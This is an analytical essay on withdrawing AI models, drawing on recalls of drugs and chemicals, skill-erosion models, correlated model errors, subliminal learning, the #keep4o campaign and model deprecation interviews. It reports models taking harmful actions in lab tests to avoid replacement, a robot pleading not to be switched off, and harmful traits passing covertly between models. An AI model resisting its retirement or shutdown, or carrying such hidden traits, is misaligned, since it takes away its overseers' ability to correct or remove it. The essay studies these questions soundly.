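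A fall of half seems too large for a tool that had been available for only four months, unless programmers spent part of the lost time finding ways around the ban. The recovery is also ambiguous, because some programmers may have gone back to working as they did before ChatGPT, while others had regained access to it. The study is therefore better evidence of how fast people evade a national block than of how fast they learn to do without AI.

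Kreitmeir and Raschky's later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used a larger sample of over 36,000 users. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The beginners may have been spending time on suggestions they could not judge, while the experienced programmers had been using ChatGPT to save time on work they already understood. If so, the harm from sudden removal depends on who was using the product and for what, and an average can hide losses among the most skilled users.

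*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu et al., 2023) compared Italian companies whose business was more exposed to generative AI with less exposed ones. During the ban, the more exposed companies' shares returned about 9% less. A company's value rests on many years of expected profits, so four weeks without a chatbot could hardly reduce it by 9%. Investors were probably also pricing in the chance that the ban would last or that stricter rules would follow. The 9% gap reflects how much they thought AI would matter to these companies in future, more than what the companies had lost by April 2023.

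Outages last only hours, but they affect users everywhere, so people can't avoid them by connecting through another country. Cheng, Lin and Zhao, in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading in US shares fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just been in the news. Some investors apparently waited for the service to return before acting on the news. Waiting made sense when everyone expected the outage to end soon, but it would not work if the service were withdrawn permanently.

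All these events happened early, when people mostly used ChatGPT as a separate website and still remembered how to work without it. Fable 5 was suspended too soon after its release to provide much more evidence, and nobody has yet observed organisations that have used AI for years suddenly lose it completely.

### When people lose the skill to do without it

People who use AI for a long time might also lose the ability to do the work themselves. This form of dependence is narrower than the loss of political influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it is easier to model. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), the physicist and mathematician Renaud Lambiotte works out its consequences for a large population whose members all do the same task, each either alone or with AI.

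A person working alone earns an amount equal to their skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, while everyone who works with AI earns the same amount, the benefit *b*. Skill rises toward 1 in people who work alone, quickly at first and then more slowly, and falls toward 0 in people who use AI. From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague and may copy that colleague's way of working, and is more likely to do so if the colleague earns more. People do not consider that if they gave up AI to imitate an expert, they would start with their own diminished skill.

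Let *x* be the share of people using AI and *m* the average skill of those who are not. When people change only by copying, the share of users changes at a rate proportional to

*x*(1 − *x*)(*b* − *m*).

AI use therefore spreads whenever it earns more than the average person earns working alone. In a population of experts, *m* is 1, so others copy a few AI users only if *b* is above 1.

Going back is harder. If everyone uses AI and has lost their skill, a person who decides to work without it earns nothing at first. They improve with practice, but meanwhile they look worse off than everyone else and may give up. Independent work spreads only if people who try it convert more than one colleague each, on average, before giving up. Lambiotte proves that this happens exactly when their average skill, over the time they hold out, is higher than *b*. With his standard settings, *b* must be below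 0.32. If people relearn skills twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49.

The gap between 0.32 and 1 means that a temporary improvement in AI can have a permanent effect. Suppose an AI tool has a benefit of 0.9, perhaps because it is good but expensive. In a population of experts, who earn 1 without it, the tool does not spread. Then the developer cuts the price and the benefit rises to 1.1. AI users earn more than experts, colleagues copy them, and eventually nearly everyone uses AI and has lost most of their skill. When the developer later restores the old price, the benefit returns to 0.9, but almost no one still has the skill to earn 1 without AI, so each person must choose between 0.9 with it and almost nothing without it.

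If people reconsider about once a week, five weeks of practice bring someone from no skill to 0.63 in the standard settings. At a benefit of 0.9, only about 3% of those who try working without AI last the five weeks, and even they still earn less than their colleagues. The population keeps using AI, although everyone would be better off if they had all kept their skills.

This example works only if people rarely change their way of working at random, for instance out of curiosity. Random switching keeps a few AI users among the experts and a few independent workers among the AI users, so both groups become easier to convert. Lambiotte calculated how the range of benefits in which either state can persist shrinks:

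| Share of decisions made at random | Experts can stay without AI if the benefit is below | A dependent population can stay with AI if the benefit is above |
|---|---:|---:|
| Almost none | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.5% | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.48 |

If 0.5% of decisions are made at random, the experts narrowly avoid adopting AI at a benefit of 0.9. At 2%, they would adopt it at that benefit without any price cut. In his own example of a temporary advantage, also with 2% of decisions made at random, the benefit rises from 0.6 to 1.2 and then returns to 0.6. If people reconsider weekly, lasting dependence occurred in none of his simulations when the rise lasted 15 weeks, in 30% when it lasted 16 weeks, and in all when it lasted 17 weeks or more. When skills eroded at a quarter of the speed, the rise had to last about 37 weeks to create lasting dependence.

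This kind of dependence differs from the usual economic account of lock-in. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) summarises the economist Brian Arthur's version, in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it, so even an inferior one can keep its market. In Lambiotte's model, the alternative to AI gets worse while AI becomes no more useful, and whoever tries to leave bears the loss.

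The model assumes that people are free to choose whether to use AI, so an order to withdraw it would change the result. If nobody could use AI, everyone would have to work alone, and in the model their skills would recover. Each person who started with no skill would lose, in total, the equivalent of five weeks of an expert's earnings. If relearning took years instead of weeks, as it does in surgery or engineering, the loss would be years of earnings. Once skills had recovered, a government could lift the order without bringing the dependence back, provided that the benefit of AI was still below 1. Above 1, people would start using AI again as soon as they could. The model therefore suggests that withdrawal would be expensive and would have to last long enough for people to relearn, but it does not show that withdrawal is impossible.

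In a second model, recovery after AI is removed would be slow but possible. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) assumes that people need some existing ability in order to learn more, so a population with ability close to zero hardly learns at all. The paper concludes that even complete removal of AI could not restore that population's ability. But under its own equation, if people do all the work themselves, ability still grows from a small base, and the growth speeds up. Ability reaches half its maximum after about 4.6 times the basic learning period, compared with 0.7 times in Lambiotte's model.

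The two models differ in how learning starts. In Lambiotte's model, beginners learn fastest, which is realistic for one person surrounded by teachers and textbooks. The other model's slow start is more realistic for a profession with nobody left to teach it. A country could probably rebuild its bookkeeping quickly from books, but it might struggle to rebuild a surgical specialty after the last experienced surgeons had retired.

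We can't tell from either model where any real profession stands. Lambiotte did not fit his model to data. Park and colleagues estimated how fast people forget in four fields from a single observation in each, and any curve with one adjustable number can pass through one point. They also fitted their model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but scores can fall for many reasons besides technology.

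The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a relative fall of about 21%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

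The fall is worrying after such a short time, but the study does not prove that AI caused it. It compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. Even if AI was responsible, the doctors kept nearly four-fifths of their previous detection rate. Without the tool, they would have missed some adenomas that they would once have found, until practice restored the skill. That would harm patients, but the doctors would still have far more skill than the population in Lambiotte's model, which has none. The study also followed the doctors for only a few months, and a new doctor who had trained with AI from the start might have less skill to fall back on.

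Skills may also fade unevenly. Park and colleagues cite research on airline pilots who could still handle the controls but had lost some of the mental skills that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of the aircraft's situation. An organisation that tested only the obvious skills might wrongly believe it could do without AI.

Who keeps the skill matters as well as how much of it is left. In some of Lambiotte's simulations, 70% of people used AI at the start and average skill was 0.6. The populations that returned to working without AI were those in which more than about two-thirds of the people still working without it were fully skilled. In the others, everyone ended up using AI. The same amount of skill had about three times as much influence among people working without AI as among AI users, who were losing it. A hospital that wanted to be able to withdraw an AI tool might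 therefore do better to keep some doctors in regular practice without it than to give every doctor an occasional refresher course.

Park and colleagues favour a similar precaution, a rule that people do 20% of tasks without AI. In their simulations, this preserved 92% more ability than having no rule. The figure depends on their assumptions, but pilots already do something similar when they practise for failures that most of them will never meet. An organisation that follows the rule loses some of AI's efficiency every year, but benefits only if somebody has to withdraw the tool. Organisations under competitive pressure are therefore likely to practise too little unless a regulator or an insurer requires it.

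## When the replacement is another AI system

The sixth enabling condition is that a substitute exists and does not carry the same hazard. AI easily meets the first part. A new drug takes years to develop and usually treats only a few illnesses, whereas a rival general-purpose model can take over a company's invoices, customer letters and programming at once. The rival may do some of this work less well, but because it is already available, withdrawing one model is less disruptive than withdrawing most drugs.

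When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, new conversations ran on the user's default model or on the older Opus 4.8. Open conversations ended with an error, and programmers had to switch their software to another Claude model themselves, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. The Pentagon also had other suppliers available. By 1 May, about two months after barring Anthropic, it had agreements with seven other companies to put AI on its classified networks, according to Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. It took months to rebuild software around the new models, which was longer than it took to find them.

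When one AI system replaces another, it is harder to be sure that the replacement lacks the hazard. If every advanced model has the hazard, replacing one with another does not remove it.

### When rival models have the same ability

Anthropic made a version of this point in its own defence when it reported that rival models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Opus 4.8, the model its customers were using instead, could find them too. If finding those flaws was dangerous, the order had moved customers from one dangerous model to another.

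This suggests that the recall was pointless, but it could also justify a wider one. Many carmakers had fitted Takata's airbags, but this excused none of them, and the recall covered them all. A government that thinks an ability is too dangerous for the public could likewise withdraw every model that has it. On the night of the order, Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic meant this as an objection, but Scher and colleagues want a halt and might see it as a reason to apply the standard.

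Whether to have no recall or a wider one depends on how dangerous the ability is, which a comparison with rivals can't show. If the hazard was instead the much stronger hacking ability behind Fable 5's safeguards, Opus 4.8 was a real substitute because it was weaker at hacking.

A hazard specific to one company's models can become common to several companies' models within months. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and kept from general release. The House Homeland Security Committee, which published this comparison, added that a US government standards agency had found Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

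### Regrettable substitution

Chemical regulators have long dealt with replacements that share the original's hazard. Shops print most receipts on thermal paper, which darkens when heat makes a dye react with another chemical in the coating. That chemical was usually bisphenol A (BPA), which can mimic the hormone oestrogen. In December 2016 the EU decided that from January 2020 it would ban thermal paper containing more than 0.02% BPA. Officials already feared that manufacturers would switch to the closely related bisphenol S (BPS), and planned a survey to check, according to INERIS's *Restriction of bisphenol A in thermal papers* (2017).

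Manufacturers did switch to bisphenol S (BPS). The European Chemicals Agency's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020) reports that use of BPS-based paper rose by 80% in 2019. The agency expected it to reach 307,000 tonnes in 2022, up from 65,000 in 2014. That would be 61% of all thermal paper in the EU, according to Chemycal's *Bisphenol S has replaced bisphenol A in thermal paper*.

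Evidence against BPS was available before the EU made its decision. Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed 32 studies and concluded that BPS and another substitute, BPF, were as hormonally active as BPA. However, in laboratory tests of oestrogen-like activity, BPS was on average about a third as potent as BPA, with individual results ranging from 1% to 90% of BPA's potency. BPF was about as potent as BPA. BPS may therefore have been a modest improvement, but it posed the same kind of hazard.

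Both BPA and BPS have two phenol groups, which make the dye darken and also help the molecule bind to oestrogen receptors. A substitute that works in the same process with little adjustment is likely to share the structure that caused the harm. Similarly, the easiest replacement for a language model is another language model, which is also the most likely to have the same fault.

The HFCs that replaced CFCs would have passed any test for ozone damage, but they warm the climate. The US Environmental Protection Agency reviews substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the agency could not use this power to make companies replace HFCs they had already adopted, because HFCs do not deplete ozone. Congress later gave the agency a separate power over HFCs. Officials who can withdraw an AI model for only one kind of hazard could likewise be unable to withdraw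 its replacement if that posed a different kind.

Regulators have responded by restricting whole classes of chemicals. The 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol limits HFCs as a group and weights each gas by its warming effect, so replacing one HFC with another that warms just as much doesn't help a country meet its limit. When the EU banned BPA in food packaging in 2024, it also banned other bisphenols that it had classified as hazardous. The Food Packaging Forum reports that the campaign group CHEM Trust called in 2020 for bisphenols to be restricted as a class.

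Switzerland banned both BPA and BPS in thermal paper in 2020. By 2021, 60.3% of the paper there used Pergafast 201, a less toxic developer, according to *Evaluating the efficiency of the 2020 ban of BPA and BPS*. Compliance was far from complete, since 19.1% of the paper contained BPS, up from 3.1% in 2013/14. But ECHA had forecast more than three times that share for the EU, which had banned only BPA.

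### Drawing a line around a class of AI

To restrict a class of AI systems, a government would have to define the class, which it could do by training compute, measured ability or design.

Compute is the easiest of these to check in advance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But if better methods keep cutting the computation needed by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a developer could match such a model three years later with about 4 × 10²³. A compute limit would miss a small model that learned from a large one, or one that became more capable by spending longer on each answer. It would also cover some large models that nobody had found dangerous.

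A line based on ability is closer to the hazard, much as the Montreal Protocol counts gases by their warming effect instead of by the tonne. Stamos, for example, suggested regulating only models that can produce complete, working cyberattacks. Testers could still miss an ability, especially one that the model concealed or that users added after release. A fixed line would eventually cover most new models, but if officials raised it as models improved, they would allow models they had once thought too dangerous.

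Officials could also define the class by design, such as every model built on a particular base model or every system that can act without a person's approval. This suits a hazard with a known cause, like the chlorine in CFCs. Researchers can rarely identify the cause of an AI model's behaviour so precisely, and a model with a different design might behave in the same way. Companies can also conceal which base model they used, as Anysphere did when it sold Composer 2 under its own name.

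Compute is therefore probably the most useful criterion for deciding which models officials should test, and ability is probably the most useful for deciding which to withdraw because of misuse. Design is a better criterion when investigators have traced a fault to an earlier model from which the affected models were developed.

### How alike different models are

Replacing one model with another works only if the second doesn't share the fault that led to the first being withdrawn. Most of the evidence on shared faults concerns ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second set of 12,032 questions, most with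 ten options, the figure for 349 models was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, even people answering independently will choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more mistakes than expected by chance. They also measured how much structure the models' texts had in common. The pairs with the least in common had about half as much excess agreement as the pairs with the most, which suggests that some replacements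 are more independent than others.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 130 models with a measure they call CAPA:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than this, and a positive score means that they make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A company that uses one AI to check the replacement for another could therefore miss faults that the checker shares.

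Goel and colleagues had to rely on multiple-choice questions, but more recent work finds similar patterns in other tasks. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which tested 12 models on 224 programming problems, programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 stock-market scenarios and measured the part of each model's trading that was not explained by the gap between a share's price and its true value. This part was more closely correlated between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no detectable difference to the correlation. Seven models make only 21 pairs, too few to rule out a small effect, but changing supplier clearly does not guarantee independence.

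None of these percentages measures the share of faults that would survive a replacement. Suppose a withdrawn model gets 100 questions wrong, and its replacement gets 50 of the same questions wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the replacement repeats 30 of the original mistakes and gives a different wrong answer to 20 questions. It answers the other 50 correctly, but will make some new mistakes on questions the withdrawn model got right.

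The models are not interchangeable either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. There may well be a model without a given known fault, but someone has to test the candidates to find out. The majority answer was less accurate than the best single model, at 84.3% compared with 90.5%.

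These studies are only indirect evidence about the most serious hazards, because two models that get the same law wrong won't necessarily both deceive their operators. Experiments on how one model passes its traits to another provide more direct evidence.

### What a successor can inherit

Chinese developers have already used distillation to copy abilities from American models, so part of a dangerous ability could survive in a competitor's model after the government withdrew the original.

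A model can also pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the preference and trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on what was left. The student became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning, and found that it also occurred when the trait was a harmful tendency and when the training data were computer code.

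van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the basic result. A student based on Alibaba's Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, named him in about 0.06%. Inspecting the data would probably not have revealed the problem. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it did barely better than guessing.

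The effect has important limits. A model from the French company Mistral showed almost none of it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and another family of models, OLMo, in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. They counted the training runs in which the student's preference became stronger than in any control:

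| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 |

The models in this comparison were tiny by current standards, with 160 million weights. The training method may matter too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues observed it in a small model when adjusting all the weights. The effect seems real but unreliable, and it is not limited to lists of numbers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student even when the student wrote all the text itself and the teacher only scored it.

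This evidence suggests that a replacement is most likely to have inherited a hidden trait if it was built on the same base as the withdrawn model and trained on that model's outputs. Developers often make successors this way, and customers find them the easiest to adopt. An unrelated model from a competitor would be safer, even if switching took longer. An order to withdraw a model for such a trait should also require its developer to list the later models trained on its outputs, because those outputs stay in use after the model is withdrawn.

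### Replacements that are not AI

A shop that wants to avoid BPA in its receipts can buy paper with a different chemical developer, buy paper that needs none, or email receipts instead. The less the substitute resembles the original, the surer the shop can be that the hazard is gone, but the more the shop has to change. The Swiss study found very little developer-free paper on the market. Most manufacturers had switched to another chemical that did the same job.

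An organisation that loses its AI model can likewise go back to earlier software, give the work to people, or stop doing it. Earlier software suits tasks with fixed rules, such as matching invoices to orders or planning delivery routes. Its faults are usually better known, and it does not acquire unexpected abilities. But it is of little use for requests that nobody foresaw, and people adopted general-purpose models in large part to handle those.

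People can take over work that needs judgement if enough of them have kept the skill. If one person could handle 100 customer exchanges a day, Airbnb would need 800 people on duty to take over the 80,000 a day that Qwen handles for it. It could find another model much faster than it could hire and train that many people. For some uses, such as writing advertising slogans, an organisation could do without a replacement for a while.

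If the hazard belongs to advanced AI as a class, the only real substitutes are people and older programs. A hospital whose emergency plan names a second AI supplier has prepared for the withdrawal of one model, but not of the whole class. It would also need to know which tasks its staff could take over, which older programs still worked, and which services it would suspend.

### When replacing one model is enough

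Many hazards are specific to one model, model family or supplier, and in those cases another AI system can be a good substitute. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. It restored the previous version within days, much as airlines restored earlier software in their Airbus jets. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms for Claude and its influence over the model, so switching to a capable model from a supplier that accepted the department's terms removed most of the problem.

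| Hazard | Effect of using an earlier version | Effect of using a rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| The latest update introduced a fault | Removes the fault | Usually removes the fault |
| The model has a hidden trait from its base model | May leave the trait in place | Usually removes it, unless the models are related |
| The supplier has unacceptable control or terms | Changes nothing | Can remove the problem, depending on the new supplier |
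| Most advanced models have the dangerous ability | Helps only if the version is too old to have it | Changes little |
| Current training methods cannot reliably set a model's goals | Probably changes little | Probably changes little |

Officials will not always know which row applies, but they can often find out by giving the proposed replacement the test that the withdrawn model failed. They should also look for new hazards, since HFCs would have passed a test for the old hazard. *The Minderoo-Monaco Commission on Plastics and Human Health* attributes the risk of further regrettable substitutions in plastics partly to weak requirements for testing chemicals before sale. The developer of a hosted model can run this comparison in days. Anthropic did so after the June order, but by then its customers were already using the replacement.

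## When an AI system or its users argue against removal

The seventh enabling condition is that a product does not influence the people who judge it. Manufacturers have often tried to influence those people themselves. In 1936 a group of American asbestos companies began paying a laboratory at Saranac Lake, New York, to test asbestos dust on animals, on condition that they controlled what it published. Some of the mice developed tumours, and the companies kept this out of the published report. For about 40 years the most influential American expert on lead poisoning was Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the company that sold the lead additive for petrol. Merck's staff drafted papers on Vioxx that academics later signed as lead authors.

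Officials can allow for this kind of influence by asking who paid for a study, or by commissioning their own. With AI, the product itself can also address users and officials directly, and it may help write the analysis that officials use to decide whether to remove it.

### Users who want a model back

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours people were protesting under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI gave the model back to paying subscribers. The protest delayed the removal by six months, until OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

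OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If 500 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, that would be 500,000 people. The share was higher among people who could choose the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, about 2% of subscribers were still choosing it.

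In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described work that depended on it. One user, who had named the companion Rui, wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For that person, no other model, however capable, could replace GPT-4o.

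People who felt that OpenAI had forced the change on them were more likely to demand rights or a say in the decision. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made such demands, compared with 15% of posts that hardly mentioned a loss of choice. The group of 31 is very small, but if the pattern is real, a safety recall would provoke more of this kind of protest than an ordinary update, because a recall cannot leave the choice to users.

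A larger study, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), followed the campaign until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions and 42% called for access to the model. Better explanations might therefore have reduced some of the opposition.

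Users also resisted milder measures. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. This resembles the partial restrictions that O'Brien and colleagues recommend as alternatives to shutdown. In 21% of the posts that made a demand, users objected to this or to other changes in how the model behaved. In a further 3.5%, they asked for long-term preservation or independent use, which for some meant publishing the weights. If OpenAI had published them, nobody could have recalled GPT-4o again. Other users tried to build their own versions without waiting for permission. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on their efforts in the week before the retirement.

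Both studies used posts found by searching for #keep4o, so they describe the campaigners and not GPT-4o's users in general. People who welcomed the change, or did not notice it, had no reason to use the hashtag. The accounts in Wu's study posted almost ten times each on average, so a fairly small group produced much of the material.

Patients have campaigned for withdrawn drugs in much the same way. In November 2000 the maker of Lotronex, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, took it off the US market after severe bowel complications and several deaths. Many patients pleaded for its return, and in 2002 the Food and Drug Administration allowed it back under restrictions. Officials could compare patients' accounts with trials of how well the drug worked. Users' accounts of friendship with a model are much harder to check, and in GPT-4o's case the friendship was part of the suspected hazard.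 According to Wu, OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal.

Regulators who withdrew medicines because of dependence had to separate a patient's craving from the patient's medical need, and users' objections to removing an AI model call for a similar distinction. A designer who had built a business around GPT-4o suffered a real loss when it was removed, and so, arguably, did a lonely person whom it comforted. Their accounts are good evidence of what they lost, but not of whether the model is safe.

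OpenAI's reversal is also weak evidence of what a government would do, because the company was not acting in an emergency and the protesters were paying customers. A regulator with proof of serious harm would have more reason to insist on removal. But users can resist a government order too, as the Pentagon staff who put off replacing Claude did.

### A model's stated wishes

Some developers now ask models about their preferences when retiring them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public or uses heavily in its own work, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and record any preferences they express about future models, but did not promise to act on those preferences.

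Anthropic gave four reasons for caution about retiring models. Users may value a particular model, researchers may want to study it, and the model might, "most speculatively", have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The fourth reason is safety, because some models have taken harmful actions in laboratory tests to avoid being replaced. Anthropic hopes models will be less likely to do this if retirement is less final.

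In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral answers about its retirement. Its answers included requests for a standard interview procedure and for more support for users attached to a particular model, and Anthropic responded to both.

The company went much further with Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that all paying users of its chat service can still use the model and that programmers can apply for access. In the interview, the model's answers expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works". Anthropic suggested a blog and promised to post weekly essays by the model for at least three months, which it would review beforehand but not edit.

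Anthropic kept Opus 3 in service after "retiring" it. This is probably harmless, since Anthropic considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model at release and nobody was trying to remove it for safety reasons. The precedent is less reassuring. Anthropic cannot afford to keep every old model running, and it chose this one partly because users and its own staff were fond of it. If other developers choose the same way, they will keep the models that people find hardest to give up.

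### The robot that asked to stay on

A plea can change what people do even when there is no reason to believe it. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, invited 89 people, nearly all of them students, to a laboratory in Germany, supposedly to help improve a small humanoid robot called Nao. Because of technical problems, the analysis included only 85 of them. Each person spent about ten minutes with the robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with the others.

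The experimenter then told each participant over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, chosen at random, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" It added that it was scared it would not "brighten up again".

| Group | Participants | Left the robot on |
|---|---:|---:|
| The robot objected | 43 | 13 (30%) |
| The robot stayed silent | 42 | 1 (2%) |

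People who switched off the objecting robot waited an average of 10 seconds before trying, compared with 4.7 seconds for the silent one. The robot's earlier friendliness made no significant difference to whether people left it on. They hesitated longest, for about 14 seconds, when a robot that had been businesslike began to plead. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression these people had formed of the robot.

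Some of the 30% of participants who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious, surprised or afraid of doing something wrong. The stakes were also very low, since nothing bad would happen if the robot stayed on, and the experimenter had presented switching it off as optional. Even so, 70% switched it off, and more would presumably have done so if they had been given a good reason.

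### Influence, or evidence of an interest

The researchers had written the robot's plea in advance, and the experimenter, in another room, chose when to play it. It therefore gave participants no information about what the robot wanted, and someone who knew this could sensibly ignore it.

A language model's plea is harder to dismiss because nobody scripted it, but there are still good reasons to discount it. Developers train models on human writing, in which characters facing death usually ask to live, so a model could produce the same words without wanting anything. Anthropic warns that a model's answers in its interviews can depend on the context, how far the model trusts the company and whether it believes the interview is genuine. Calm answers are just as hard to interpret. Opus 3's interview included the statement "I'm at peace with my own retirement", but Anthropic wants to train models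 to regard retirement more positively. If that training works, a model will give calm answers whether or not retirement harms it.

A model's plea against removal might instead be weak evidence of an interest that counts morally. The model might be capable of being harmed, and preferences it expressed consistently, in many contexts and without prompting, would be one of the few observable signs of this. Anthropic regards this as uncertain and acts partly as a precaution. Someone who takes the possibility seriously need not believe every plea, but would look for other evidence, such as whether the preference persists when the question changes and whether anything inside the model corresponds to it.

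When authorities withdrew drugs, aircraft and chemicals, they had to weigh harm to patients, passengers, workers and the environment, along with manufacturers' losses. They never had to ask whether the withdrawal would wrong the product itself, because nobody had grounds to think that a Vioxx tablet or a 737 MAX could experience anything or prefer one outcome to another.

Farm animals are the closest precedent for withdrawing a product that may have interests of its own. Britain slaughtered more than four million cattle to control BSE, or mad cow disease. Most people accept that cattle can suffer, but officials judged that the danger to people mattered more. A product's interests would therefore be weighed in deciding whether to withdraw it, but would not automatically prevent its withdrawal.

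A developer can stop running an AI model, keep its weights and start it again later, an option that did not exist with cattle. If models have interests, deleting the weights would presumably be worse than suspending the model, and most emergencies require only suspension. Concern for a model's possible interests therefore seldom gives officials a reason to delay switching it off.

### Skill in argument

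A model might talk people into keeping it even without pleading. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments on AI persuasion, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) and later published in *Science*. They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

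Adapting arguments to the individual added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the average effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 with a basic instruction. Larger models were more persuasive, but training methods mattered more. One technique generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most persuasive. It made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A company or group of users campaigning to keep a system would therefore not need that system to argue for them.

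Greater persuasiveness came with somewhat lower accuracy. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Several of the same researchers tested AI against skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Some could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

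| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
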